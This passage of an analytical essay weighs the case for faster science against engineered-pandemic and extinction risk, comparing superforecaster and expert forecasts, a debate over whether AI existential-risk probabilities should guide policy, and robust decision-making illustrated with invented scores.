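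Clancy's first reason is that the people who best understood others' views expected less danger. Among superforecasters, the top fifth at predicting other participants' forecasts put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, while the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy infers that people who understood the opposing arguments tended to find the lower estimates more convincing.

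Another explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Most participants gave low estimates, so anyone who made this assumption would predict the others well if their own estimate was low but not if it was 30%, whether or not they understood the arguments. This result would appear even if the high estimates were correct, so it is weak evidence about the risk.

Clancy's second reason is that pessimism seems to be a general trait. Participants also estimated the chance that a natural event, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The third of participants most worried about AI gave 0.14%, and the third least worried gave 0.01%. AI has little to do with supervolcanoes, so at least one of these groups is probably biased. Clancy thinks pessimists are drawn to studying catastrophes, while superforecasters who are too pessimistic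 or too optimistic find out when their forecasts fail.

The forecasts of natural risks don't clearly show which group is wrong. If very large eruptions happen once every 17,000 years on average, the chance of one between 2022 and 2100 is about 0.46%. The pessimists' 0.14% would be about right if a third of such eruptions killed a tenth of humanity, and the optimists' 0.01% if only one in 46 did. The argument about who chooses to study catastrophes is better, though a similar bias could affect forecasters if people who worry about humanity's future are more likely to become forecasters. Feedback on elections and wars also may not correct someone's views on events that almost never happen.

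His third reason is the track record of experts, which he admits is scant. In a survey about the effects of development programmes two to nine years ahead, superforecasters and academics were about equally good at single best guesses, but superforecasters gave better ranges. In another project, experts estimated how likely various groups were to attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. Their estimates add up to 1.23 expected attacks at the low end, 2.75 in the middle and 5.4 at the high end, and there was apparently one attack.

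One attack fits the low estimate best, but it doesn't rule out the middle one. If attacks happen independently and 2.75 is the right average, the chance of seeing one or none is still 24%. Only the high estimate, under which that chance is about 3%, fits badly. The tournament's scores compare the two groups more directly, and they show no overall advantage for superforecasters.

The argument about who becomes an expert probably holds up best. It could justify leaning towards the superforecasters, but odds of three to one look high now that their short-term record is no better than the experts'. Their mistakes about AI also matter to Clancy's model. If AI advances faster than they expected, small groups may be able to engineer viruses sooner, but the current epistemic regime may also end sooner, which would leave less time for either the danger or the benefits of science to matter.

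### Whether the trend outweighs the danger

Clancy's claim about the trend holds up well in his model if we consider only deaths in pandemics that leave survivors or, as in his simpler models, treat extinction as only the deaths it causes. Weighted three to one, the two groups' forecasts average about 0.011% extra mortality a year, roughly a twelfth of the 0.13% needed to cancel the benefits. Doubting the forecasters doesn't easily change this result, because reaching 0.13% would take about a 13% credence that engineered pandemics will kill 1% of humanity every year, ten times the Covid death rate of 2021.

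The claim is less secure if the current regime is likely to end soon. If the exit rate is 5% a year instead of 2%, the break-even value in the model with constant population growth is 0.014%, only slightly above the 0.011%.

Clancy puts the chance that the risk of extinction makes faster science not worthwhile at about 6% (25% × 50% × 50%). He concludes that faster science is more than 90% likely to be good for us, but recognises that a large enough loss in the remaining cases could outweigh the gains.

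We can estimate how large that loss has to be. With only a 6% chance that the extra danger exists, the experts' thresholds of 95 and 472 years of today's welfare become about 17 times as high. A pause is then worthwhile only if humanity's future beyond the current regime is worth more than roughly 1,600 to 8,000 years. (This is an approximation. The benefits of science are somewhat larger if the superforecasters are right, and including that raises the range to about 2,000 to 9,500 years.)

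If every future century is as good as this one, a future worth 1,600 years corresponds to a constant extinction risk of about 6% a century, and one worth 8,000 years to about 1.2%. Someone who expects less risk than that after the current regime would favour the pause, even though she thinks faster science is probably good. Changing the odds on the forecasters from three to one to even would double the 6% and halve both thresholds in years. That change is modest compared with the disagreement about the value of the future, where estimates can easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

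These thresholds leave out the cases, equally likely on Clancy's figures, where faster science makes humanity safer. How much those cases offset the extra risk in the others depends on how science speeds up. Suppose that, at the normal pace of science, the danger would start in 15 years and end in 65. A single extra year's worth of progress now would move both dates a year earlier, so the danger would still last 50 years. If science instead ran 2% faster throughout, the danger would last 49 years. A one-off gain before the danger starts therefore offsets little of the extra risk, while a lasting improvement in how science works could offset much more.

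Given his exit rate, Clancy's claim that the trend outweighs the forecasts is well supported for ordinary mortality. For extinction, his figures support the narrower claim that faster science probably does no harm. Whether faster science is worth the risk depends on the value of the distant future, which we can't determine from historical trends.

### Whether governments should use such probabilities

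The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates like these. They say a forecaster can justify a probability in only a few ways. She can count similar past events, but there are none for human extinction from AI. She can derive it from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Or she can rely on her judgement, which people can trust only if she has a good record on similar questions.

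Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no forecasting record of practical length could show who is good at judging very small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives an event's true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two give the same answer 99% of the time, and their scores differ very little on the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling them apart would take on the order of a trillion forecasts with Brier scores, or a hundred million with a scoring rule that punishes confident mistakes more heavily. Someone could overestimate one-in-a-million risks by a factor of 10,000, and no one could tell from her record.

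They also object on political grounds that a government restricting people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's guess is not such a reason. They therefore place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI. They add that forecasting experts deserve more trust than AI experts if someone has to choose between them. The tournament's first scores, published a year later, do not support that preference.

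Molly Hickman of the forecasting website Metaculus replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that people make claims about the future anyway, and that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers. Numbers make disagreements clear and let people track how opinion changes. Metaculus gave a 34% chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine on 15 December 2021 and about 70% by 11 February 2022, two weeks before it happened. In the same period, some news articles called an invasion unlikely and others called it a distinct possibility.

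Another of her examples shows an advantage of using numbers, though she may not have intended it to. She imagines someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a particular huge cyberattack at 1%, and who would raise the first estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These three numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one in a thousand risk is one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Nobody could have found the contradiction if the person had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying" instead.

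Hickman's examples don't show that anyone can estimate extinction risk accurately, because the Ukraine forecasts could be checked within weeks. But people who reject numerical estimates still have to judge the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that risk managers often have to rely on imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Narayanan and Kapoor make a judgement about probability themselves when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They want policies that fit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter AI Snake Oil, objected that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, and asked whether the policies shouldn't help in that case too.

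Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, gives no probabilities. It recommends reducing uncertainty and making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe could support much of that. The two sides disagree more sharply about burdensome restrictions, where the size of the risk matters most.

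### Choosing a policy without a precise probability

Robust decision-making is a method for situations like this, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Instead of agreeing on one forecast and choosing the best policy for it, analysts look for a policy that does reasonably well in many possible futures:

1. List the available policies and a wide range of futures, using different models if people disagree about the equations.
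2. Work out how well each policy would do in each future.
3. Calculate each policy's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future.
4. Look for a policy with tolerable regret in most futures, find out where it fails, and try to improve it.

The following example uses invented scores. A government can speed up science, slow it down, or speed it up while paying for safeguards, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring for new diseases.

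| Policy | Score if danger is low | Score if danger is high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster science only | 100 | −300 | 350 |
| Slower science | −100 | 50 | 200 |
| Faster science with safeguards | 85 | 20 | 30 |

In hindsight, some other policy always scores higher than faster science with safeguards, but never by much. Faster science with safeguards has the highest average score if the probability of high danger is between about 4.5% and 86%. People who disagree about the danger as much as the superforecasters and experts did could therefore support the same policy, unless some of them put the probability of high danger below 4.5%.

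This is close to what Clancy recommends. He thinks philanthropists should treat faster science and lower risk as separate goals and pursue both, with more weight on faster science. In his view, they can usually ignore how a project to speed up science affects catastrophic biological risk, except in unusually dangerous fields such as research that makes viruses more infectious. He compares this approach to a government that cuts taxes to encourage growth while subsidising renewable energy to limit climate change.

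The approach depends on effective safeguards. If they prevented only half as much harm in the example, the combined policy would score −140 when danger is high, and it would be the best choice only if the probability of high danger were between about 9% and 49%. At Clancy's 6%, faster science alone would do slightly better.

Which policy is robust also depends on which futures people include and how bad they consider them. Suppose high danger means a real chance of extinction, so that faster science alone scores −30,000 and safeguards reduce the loss only to −3,000. Slower science then has the smallest possible regret, and it also has the highest average score if the probability of high danger is above about 6%. People who value the distant future very differently may therefore still disagree about which policy is robust.
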